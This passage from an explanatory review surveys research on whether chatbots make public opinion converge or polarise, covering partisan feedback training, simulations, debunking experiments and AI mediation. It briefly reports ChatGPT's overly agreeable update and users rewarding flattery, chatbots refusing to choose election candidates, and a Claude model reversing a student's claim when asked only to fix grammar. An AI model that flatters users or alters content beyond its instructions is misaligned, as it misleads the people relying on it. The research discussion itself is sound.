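The first five results are statistically significant. The two yearly trends contradict each other, so the case for lock-in depends mainly on the version switches. Most other influences on users change gradually, so a sudden bend in the trend on the day of a switch suggests that the new version contributed to it. The bends mostly remained when the researchers measured diversity in other ways, though one measure pointed upwards after GPT-3.5's January 2024 version. In the comparison of heavy users with themselves, all six variants of the analysis showed a fall, but only two of the falls were significant.

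### Other explanations for the drops

A new version could change what people ask about without having learned from them, for example by being better at some tasks. The lock-in hypothesis also requires it to have learned from recent human data. GPT-3.5's new versions did not do this through newer pretraining text. Microsoft's *gpt-35-turbo-16k* lists September 2021 as the end of the training data for both the June 2023 version and the one before it, and OpenRouter's *OpenAI* lists the same date for the January 2024 version. Any feedback must have entered through post-training, and OpenAI has not published the data that would show whether it did.

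The mix of users may also have changed. Hicke and Tomlinson (2026), in *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, followed about 12,000 users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot and found that individuals hardly changed their habits. Users as a group changed about three times as much, mainly because newcomers behaved differently from early users. In WildChat, Hicke and Tomlinson found that requests to generate text grew from 22.8% to 55.3% of tasks, which could easily change the range of subjects.

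People may also settle into routines of their own. *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno, 2026) found that WildChat users' requests became more uniform with experience and that their phrasing settled within a handful of conversations. Moving from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 made users experiment again, so a new model can also increase diversity. Qiu and colleagues' comparison of heavy users controls for time and for how long each person had used the site, which should remove some but not all of these influences.

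Qiu and colleagues describe the WildChat dataset as free of self-selection bias. But *WildChat* (2024), the paper that introduced the dataset, warns that most users probably came from the technology community, that links on Reddit may have attracted particular groups, and that anonymity may have attracted people who wanted toxic conversations.

The biggest problem is that the measure tracks the subjects people discuss, not their opinions about them. If one user defends abortion and another condemns it, both mention the same concept. A fall in diversity could therefore mean that people discussed fewer subjects but disagreed about them as much as before. Qiu and colleagues say they are not certain why the drops occurred and call for randomised experiments. The WildChat results are a reason to run those experiments but are weak evidence that chatbots make people agree.

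### Do partisans choose different chatbots?

Feedback can drive models apart only if their audiences already differ. Törnberg and colleagues draw on an experiment, reported by several of them in a separate paper, in which 1,884 Americans judged answers from four AI systems and later chose one to use, with a reward for accuracy. Some saw brand names and others saw neutral labels. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to choose Grok and less likely to choose Claude. The parties' choices differed by 10.3 percentage points in the first task and 19.9 points in a later one with the reward.

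Participants returned to a model they had previously preferred 71% of the time, compared with the 25% expected by chance. Based on Törnberg and colleagues' figures for the two groups, the rate was about 77% with brand names and 65% without them, so brand loyalty explains only part of the effect. People may also return to the model they think is best.

Signs of the same sorting also appear outside the laboratory. *@Grok Is This True?* covers 1.67 million fact-checking requests on X between February and September 2025. People who asked Grok were much more likely to be Republicans than Democrats, while the reverse was true for Perplexity, a rival chatbot. Both were available on X, so the platform's overall politics cannot explain the difference. But most people who use a chatbot for work or homework have never asked one to settle a political argument, and they may choose a chatbot mainly for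 its price and quality.

### Training models on partisan feedback

Törnberg and colleagues next tested whether different audiences would make identical models diverge. They used DPO to train two copies of a model on the preferences of simulated users. One copy's users were 90% Democrats and 10% Republicans, and the other's were the reverse. The questions and real answer patterns came from Pew surveys. For each of 500 questions, the model generated eight possible answers, and each of 50 simulated users preferred the one most popular with their party.

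They tested the copies on 160 other questions that divide the parties. The table shows how often the two copies chose different answers. The figures for stronger training are averages of five runs.

| Model | Stronger training | Lighter training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 40.9% | 3.1% |
| Mistral-7B | 12.1% | 3.8% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 20.6% | not tested |

Stronger training meant going through the data twice instead of once and making larger adjustments each time. In every run, the copy trained on mostly Democratic feedback gave answers that were, on average, more popular with Democrats.

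Some of the effect spread to subjects the feedback had not covered. When the researchers removed a whole area, such as foreign policy, from the training questions, the two Qwen copies still disagreed on an average of 39.8% of questions about the removed area, across four areas. Mistral's copies shifted consistently in the expected direction mainly on economic policy and welfare. The direction of the shift in GPT-OSS varied with the subject and the wording of the prompt.

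### How realistic was the feedback?

A 90/10 audience is far more partisan than anything in the choice experiment. With two equally popular chatbots and two parties of equal size, a 20-point gap would give the chatbots audiences split 60/40 and 40/60.

The simulated users were also more united than real partisans. If 70% of Democrats and 30% of Republicans preferred answer A to answer B, every simulated Democrat would choose A and every simulated Republican would choose B.

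| Audiences and how they vote | Support for A in the mostly Democratic audience | Support for A in the mostly Republican audience | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90/10, each party united | 90% | 10% | 80 points |
| 90/10, realistic disagreement | 66% | 34% | 32 points |
| 60/40, realistic disagreement | 54% | 46% | 8 points |

In this example, the experiment's feedback differs ten times as much as feedback from the most realistic audiences would. Real users also reward clear writing and working code, and most of their ratings have nothing to do with politics. A large volume of feedback might partly make up for this. When the researchers raised the number of simulated users per question from 10 to 50 in a smaller model, disagreement between the copies rose from 20.6% to 32.9%. Törnberg and colleagues describe the 90/10 design as a stress test, not an estimate of what happens in commercial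 products.

### Pooling feedback

If separate audiences push models apart, a company could train all its models on feedback from everyone. Törnberg and colleagues tested this with copies of Qwen2.5-0.5B by gradually replacing each copy's partisan feedback with feedback from the whole survey population.

| Share of feedback from the whole population | Questions on which the copies disagreed |
|---|---|
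| 0% | 31.9% |
| 25% | 21.3% |
| 50% | 16.9% |
| 75% | 10.0% |
| 100% | 3.8% |

This is a large and steady fall, but it comes from a single run at each level with one very small model.

The last row also helps fill a gap in the main experiment. Training involves chance, so two copies can give different answers even if their feedback comes from the same kind of audience. The experiment included no such pairs, so some of the disagreement in the three larger models could be random. However, chance alone would be unlikely to produce differences in the expected political direction in all five runs. With full pooling, both copies of the small model learned from separate random samples of the same population, which is close to the missing comparison. Their 3.8% disagreement suggests that chance explains little of the 31.9%.

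It also makes the results of lighter training look much weaker. Copies given lighter training disagreed on 3.1% and 3.8% of questions, about five or six out of 160, and the fully pooled copies disagreed just as often. The gap in the partisan popularity of their answers was also similar, at about 1.1 to 1.2 percentage points under lighter training and 0.9 points under full pooling, according to figures the researchers use in their simulation. The models and training settings differed, so the comparison is rough, but lighter training on partisan feedback may have had almost no effect.

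### Would the gap keep growing?

The last step, in which people notice the new differences and sort themselves further, has only been simulated. The simulation has 5,000 users and four models, each with a position from −1 (left) to +1 (right). In each round, users tend to choose a model close to their own views. Each model then moves a fraction η of the way towards its users' average feedback and a fraction λ of the way back to the centre (0).

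In the main simulation, small initial differences between the models grew, and models that began slightly to the left or right usually stayed on that side. When the researchers shuffled the feedback so that each model learned from random users, the models hardly separated. Pooling had a similar effect.

Whether the differences grow depends on α, which measures how strongly users prefer a politically closer model. By a rough calculation from the simulation's equations, small differences grow only if

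0.41 × α × η > η + λ

where 0.41 is the average user's distance from the centre. At the main settings (η = 0.05 and λ = 0.01), α must be above about 2.9. The researchers used 4. From the choice experiment they derive four estimates, ranging from 1.0 to 4.0 depending on the task and on how different the models are assumed to have seemed to participants. Only the highest is above 2.9. A habit of returning to the same model could make growth possible at lower values, and Törnberg and colleagues themselves conclude that the experiment is compatible with growth or no growth.

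Even when the models separate, they don't become more partisan than their audiences. If a model's users have an average position of f, the model settles at ηf/(η + λ), or 0.83f at the main settings. An audience at +0.3 would pull its model to +0.25. The users' views never change in the simulation, so it shows how sources of political information could split, but not how the public could polarise, which would also require the models to change their users' minds.

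### Have chatbots already separated?

Current models can differ greatly in which party's candidates they pick. *AI也有政黨傾向？* (林, 2026), an article on the Taiwanese news site Yam, describes a test in which the research group Convovo asked two models to name one candidate in each of 479 American races. When the models chose a major-party candidate, GPT-6.1 Sol picked the Democrat 97% of the time and Grok 4.7 picked the Republican 92% of the time. Both models refused more than a fifth of the requests. When Convovo turned off web search and listed the candidates, Grok refused all three attempts in 441 races. According to Convovo, the ordinary ChatGPT and Grok apps also declined to answer.

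These differences don't show that feedback drove the models apart, because owners can also make their chatbots differ on purpose, as xAI did when it rewrote Grok's instructions. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* found that, of the seven chatbots it tested, only Grok had changed significantly as politics in Washington changed. Two of the seven were openly political, so some companies are already building models for one side without waiting for feedback to move them there.

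Feedback can affect a commercial model, however. *Don't Let AI Choose Your Politics For You* recounts that OpenAI withdrew an update that had made ChatGPT too agreeable and promised to rely less on short-term feedback. Such sycophancy could work against separation, because a chatbot that tells both parties what they want to hear gives neither much reason to leave for a rival.

Törnberg and colleagues found some support for this trade-off. When they trained models on feedback labelled with the user's party, Mistral changed 19% to 24% of its answers depending on the party named, while Qwen changed only 3% to 4%. In the main experiment, Qwen's copies had separated the most and Mistral's the least. They did only one run per model, however. CITP found only a tiny shift towards users' own parties in real ChatGPT accounts.

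### What makes each outcome more likely?

Opinions are more likely to converge if most people use the same model, it learns from all of them, and they treat its answers as independent evidence. Models are more likely to drift apart if people each pick a chatbot for its politics and each company trains heavily on its own users' ratings. Both could happen at once, with Republicans converging around one chatbot and Democrats around another.

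Pooling feedback keeps models from separating, but it also creates the single shared loop that Qiu and colleagues worry about. *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* (2026) illustrates this trade-off with a simulation of 100 writers using an AI assistant that learned from their writing. The diversity of their language ended at 0.057 when the assistant learned from the whole group, and at 0.171 when it learned from each writer separately. The simulation represented writing styles as abstract numbers, so the result may not carry over to political opinions.

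Companies could also pool feedback without simply following the majority. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026) defines a neutral answer as one that both sides approve of to a similar degree, and collected 208,152 ratings from 7,434 people to measure this. Suppose 60% of users are liberal and 40% conservative. An answer that pleases every liberal and no conservative gets 60% approval overall, while one that pleases 55% of each group gets 55%. A system that rewards overall approval would favor the first answer, while one that rewards balanced approval would favor the second.

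Outsiders cannot tell which process is under way, because companies disclose little about how they use feedback. The most useful records would show how much of a model's post-training comes from users' ratings, which users supply them, and whether the company uses ratings from one product to train another. A company could also test the effect by retraining two copies of a model, one on its own users' feedback and the other on the same amount from a politically balanced group. If the copies gave the same political answers, feedback would not be driving that company's model away from its rivals.

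Testing for lock-in requires evidence about people's opinions. A company could give a new version of its model to a random half of its users, leave the rest on the old one, and survey both groups before and after. If opinions converged more in the group with the new version, the update would be the cause. To show that feedback was responsible, the company would need a third group using a version with the same improvements but no training on recent user feedback.

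## Could AI make public discussion more moderate instead?

If chatbots do make people's opinions converge, they might not produce the false consensus that Qiu and colleagues fear. In 2026, the American journalist Dylan Matthews, the philosopher Dan Williams, and the Financial Times data journalist John Burn-Murdoch argued that chatbots could repair some of the damage done by social media.

### Why chatbots might moderate opinion

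Matthews, in *Pro-social media*, divides communication technologies into two kinds. Diverging technologies give people access to a wider range of accounts of the world. The printing press did this in the 16th century, and social media does it now by showing each user a different feed. Converging technologies, such as network television, give most people much the same account. In the mid-1960s, 90% of American televisions in use at dinner time showed one of three network newscasts. Matthews expects chatbots to be a converging technology, because a company's chatbot behaves in much the same way for everyone until a user gives it some context.

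Matthews gives the example of an argument on X after an immigration agent shot and killed Renee Good in her car in Minneapolis. When users asked Grok whether Good had been trying to run the agent over, it answered that she had not, which angered many conservatives in the thread. Matthews writes that chatbots from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google gave similar answers.

Williams argues that opinion will converge on the views of experts. *Can AI save the integrity of our news systems?* (Roper, 2026) quotes him as calling language models "a technocratising force". According to a summary on the Ukrainian site Hvylya, Williams thinks social media helped populists less by spreading fake news than by showing voters how widespread non-elite opinions were.

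That fits the Pittsburgh experiment, in which learning that a view was common made people more willing to act on it in public. A comment thread shows readers how many others hold a view, but a chatbot's answer usually doesn't. People who switched from social media to chatbots would therefore lose one of the signals that weaken norms, even if their own opinions never changed as a result of using the chatbots.

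Commercial incentives may also favor moderation. Kotran (2026), in *Is AI a moderating our information landscape?*, points out that social media companies profit from engagement, whereas AI companies build their models mainly for businesses. Customers such as lawyers and investment bankers need accurate answers, and the public gets the same models. But Brady and Finkel, in *Social media polarized us. AI is about to make it worse*, reply that a free product funded by advertising makes money by capturing attention. Advertising would give an AI company some of the same incentives as a social network. Users' own preferences could have a similar effect, since participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments rated flattering answers more highly.

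Chatbots sound balanced largely because companies train them to. Mihm (2026), in *AI may reverse political polarization. Don't get excited yet*, argues less convincingly that they are moderate because models produce the most likely answer and so tend towards the middle. But the most likely answer is the most common one, which may not be in the middle. If 45% of writers are far to the left on an issue, 40% are far to the right and 15% are in between, the most likely answer is far to the left.

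All of these arguments also depend on people using chatbots for politics instead of social media. *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026) predicts that AI will mostly reinforce existing habits, and that most people will keep consuming relatively little political news.

### Burn-Murdoch's simulation

Burn-Murdoch published his argument on 28 March 2026. His survey data came from the Cooperative Election Study, a large survey of Americans, according to Language Log's *AI ↔ Social Media?* (2026). He also ran a simulation, which James Rosen-Birch, a critic of the column, describes in UnHerd (2026).

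Burn-Murdoch had language models play the users. He gave half of them political views based on survey data and the other half none, then had them discuss political subjects with the main chatbots. He estimated each user's final position as a weighted average of their original position (80%) and the chatbot's answer (20%).

Hvylya reports that all the chatbots nudged users towards more moderate views. Grok moved them towards the centre-right, while GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek moved them towards the centre-left by similar amounts. Grok therefore moved most users to the right but made the most conservative ones more moderate.

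Much of this result follows from the averaging, which brings users closer together whenever the chatbot gives them all the same answer, even an extreme one. Suppose two users stand at −8 and +8 on a scale from −10 (left) to +10 (right), and a chatbot's answer to both is −2. The users move to −6.8 and +6, so the gap between them shrinks by a fifth, from 16 points to 12.8. If the chatbot's answer to both were +10, the gap would shrink by the same amount, but the users' average position would move two points to the right.

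The simulation could still reveal where the chatbots' answers lie and whether they change with the user. Let c be the difference between the answers two users get, as a share of the difference between the users themselves. The gap that remains afterwards is

(0.8 + 0.2c) × the original gap

The gap shrinks by 20% if c is 0, stays the same if c is 1, and grows if c is above 1. In Timoneda's audit, GPT-5.5's answers on abortion differed by 3.6 points out of 10 between strongly liberal and strongly conservative users. If those users were at opposite ends of the scale, c would be 0.36 and the gap would shrink by 13%. Sycophancy, which Matthews names as his main doubt, would therefore have to be much stronger than this to stop the gap from shrinking.

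But the 20% weight is an assumption. Rosen-Birch objects that Burn-Murdoch based it on an experiment, evidently Hackenburg and colleagues', in which the chatbots had instructions to persuade people. Simulated users also can't choose whether to have the conversation, and other simulations have found that language models tend to be less varied and more polite than the people they play.

*DeliberationBench* is a better test, because its participants were real people and its chatbots had no side to argue for. The gap between Democrats and Republicans hardly changed, though it should have shrunk by a fifth if both parties had received the same answers and Burn-Murdoch's formula were correct. However, Mihm mentions a study in the *Journal of Computer-Mediated Communication* which found that people tended to moderate their views after discussing politics with chatbots. So it is still unclear whether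 ordinary political conversations with chatbots bring people closer together.

### Do people give up extreme beliefs?

People can become more moderate by being less hostile, less extreme or less varied in their views, and one can happen without the others. Suppose five people hold positions of −4, −2, 0, 2 and 4 on a scale where 0 is the centre, and all of them move to 3. They now agree completely, but their average distance from the centre has risen from 2.4 to 3, and they may be just as hostile as before to anyone who disagrees.

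The best evidence that AI can make people's beliefs less extreme comes from experiments on conspiracy theories. In 2024 Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they found convincing and explain why. A chatbot then argued against it using evidence that addressed each person's reasons. Belief fell by 0.79 standard deviations in one experiment and 1.15 in another, which are unusually large effects for a correction. Two months later, belief had not substantially recovered.

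In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) investigated why this works. They repeated the experiment with 1,290 believers and varied either GPT-4's instructions or what participants knew about the conversation.

| Version of the conversation | Average fall in belief (0–100 scale) |
|---|---|
| Original version | 10.9 |
| AI informs instead of persuading | 11.6 |
| AI keeps its replies short | 13.8 |
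| Participants know the AI will try to persuade them | 9.1 |
| Participants are told it is a debate | 11.9 |
| AI persuades without facts or reasoning | 3.8 |

Only the version without facts was clearly less effective than the original. The experiment could reliably detect only gaps of about six or seven points, so it could have missed smaller differences.

A second experiment, with 903 believers and GPT-5.2, included a control group that talked to the AI about an unrelated subject, such as cats and dogs. Belief fell by 14.6 points among people who discussed their conspiracy theory and by 1.4 in the control group. Among people who started on the "true" side of the scale, 23% of those who discussed their theory ended on the "false" side, compared with 1.5% of the control group. A single message tailored to the person's belief had about 79% of the effect of a full conversation.

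These are large effects on beliefs that many psychologists considered nearly immune to evidence. Participants did not know when they signed up that the study was about conspiracy theories, so it did not attract only people who wanted to debate them. But the same three researchers ran both the original and the new experiments, so an independent replication would be valuable.

In all of these experiments, the researchers had also instructed the chatbot to challenge the belief. The same method could probably spread false beliefs too, since the fact-filled arguments in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiment persuaded people despite being less accurate. Ordinary chatbots may sometimes correct people without special instructions. Mihm cites a Brennan Center report in which chatbots gently pushed back on claims of election fraud. However, someone who stops believing an election was stolen may still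 want the same policies as before.

### Does AI make disagreement less hostile?

AI can make people more tolerant of their opponents without changing anyone's position, which is close to the ideal result for anyone worried about affective polarisation. Argyle, Bail and colleagues' messaging assistant did this in 2023 in conversations about gun control. It suggested ways for one person to reword a message, such as making it more polite or acknowledging the other person's point.

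Social media companies may have little reason to offer such tools. In *AI summaries in social media improve dialogue but reduce engagement*, Heseltine, Bail and colleagues (2026) ran two experiments on simulated social media sites. AI-written summaries improved the quality of people's comments but reduced engagement, which advertisers pay for. Møller and colleagues found that some AI tools made participants rate the discussion as worse.

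Outside experiments, hostility on r/politics fell slightly after ChatGPT's release, but the end of an election campaign could explain that.

Other researchers have used AI to find statements that people who disagree can accept. In 2024 Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind described the Habermas Machine, named after the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Each member of a group writes an opinion on an issue. One model drafts group statements, and another predicts how much the participants will endorse each draft. The participants then criticise the leading draft, and the system revises it.

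More than 5,000 people in Britain took part. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports that more than 56% preferred the AI's statements, and *Habermolt* (2026) reports that these statements outperformed those of human mediators. The lead is modest, but an AI mediator can handle far more groups than people could. The system also included dissenting opinions in its statements instead of writing only for the majority.

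People who agree on a statement may still disagree on the issue, because they can endorse the same vague sentence for different reasons. *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) notes that the system also gives participants no new information. A researcher named Volpe objects that Habermas himself did not think deliberation should aim at consensus. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026), by Tessler and colleagues, suggests that a mediator could instead record where a group agrees and where it still disagrees. This might reduce hostility while preserving the variety of opinions.

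### Does everyone end up writing the same thing?

Agreement is less impressive if it comes from everyone using the same source. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) asked 100 Americans to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness. They randomly assigned 55 people to a group that could use GPT-4o-mini and 45 to a group that wrote without AI. Of the 55, 27 relied on the model for much of their text. The share of neutral essays was 68.9% higher among these heavy users than in the group without AI.

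This is a relative increase. If 30% of the people without AI had written neutral essays, about 51% of the heavy users would have done so. The comparison was only partly random, because the researchers randomly assigned access to the model but participants decided how much to use it. People with no firm opinion may have been more willing to let AI write the essay. Comparing all 55 people who had access with all 45 who did not would avoid this problem.

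The result also concerns essays, not beliefs. Heavy users said their essays were less creative and less in their own voice, so some may have kept a firm opinion while submitting a neutral text. If they posted such texts online, readers might think fewer people held strong views, which could slow a shift in norms. However, the question about money and happiness is not political, and the study relied on GPT-4o to identify neutral essays.

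In another part of the study, Abdulhai and colleagues had three models revise 86 student essays about self-driving cars, written in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. The students' own revisions were small and changed their essays in different directions. The models made larger changes, mostly in the same direction, and tended to make the essays more favourable to self-driving cars. One student wrote that the perks "do not outweigh the persistent cons". A Claude model asked to correct only the grammar reversed this claim, writing that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits.

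The models also used more emotional language, both positive and negative, so the essays became more alike without becoming calmer or more neutral. Röttger and colleagues likewise found that AI made writers seem more extreme. The essays about money may have become neutral because of the type of request. Someone who asks a chatbot to write an essay may give it only a question, which it can answer in a balanced way, while someone who asks it to improve a draft has already given it a position to strengthen.

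The evidence is therefore strongest that AI reduces variety, at least in what people write with it. AI can make people less hostile or less extreme, but the evidence for this comes mainly from tools that researchers designed for that purpose.

### Who decides what counts as moderate?

Matthews finds it reassuring that Grok's answers did not reflect Musk's politics when users asked about the shooting in Minneapolis. But those users asked about a particular event that was captured on video. xAI has changed Grok's answers on more overtly political subjects by rewriting its instructions, with notorious results in July 2025. The owner of a moderate chatbot can make it partisan the same way, and the change would reach all its users at once.

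Companies could also stop giving everyone the same default. Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, argues that training on average preferences neglects people with minority preferences. If 60% of raters prefer direct answers and 40% prefer careful qualifications, the model learns to be direct with everybody. She wants models to adapt to each person, and cites improvements of 15% to 30% on a standard benchmark, which gives companies a reason to try. This could preserve more variety, but it would weaken the shared default that Matthews's argument depends on. Gârbacea acknowledges the risk of filter bubbles and proposes limits on how far models should adapt.

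Some people reject expert opinion, and they may see a chatbot that moderates towards it as one more institution working against them. Costello and colleagues provide some evidence on this from their second experiment and the two from 2024, which together included 2,594 people. Among those whose trust in AI was one standard deviation below average, the conversation still reduced conspiracy beliefs by 10.7 points. Each extra point of trust on a seven-point scale added about two points to the effect.

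Distrust therefore weakened the effect but did not come close to eliminating it. But those participants had agreed to take part in a study, whereas a distrustful person at home can close the chatbot or choose one with a different political slant. The experiments also did not test whether repeated corrections make people trust experts less.

An answer can be judged without experts by whether it gets balanced approval from both sides. Jonathan Stray, of the Center for Human-Compatible AI, proposed a version of this standard in *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* (2025). In his version, as many people as possible on each side should also consider the answer fair to their perspective. A chatbot that met this standard would give neither side much reason to leave, but an accurate answer might fail it when one side is wrong about the facts.

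The network television era shows how moderation can affect norms. In 1961, Matthews recounts, the head of CBS fired the journalist Howard K. Smith for "editorializing" in favour of the Freedom Riders, activists who challenged racial segregation on buses in the American South. A few years later, Smith could say the same things without trouble, because the mood of the country and its news organisations had changed. A chatbot that kept people close to accepted opinion might slow the return of open racism, but one in 1961 might also have slowed acceptance of civil rights.
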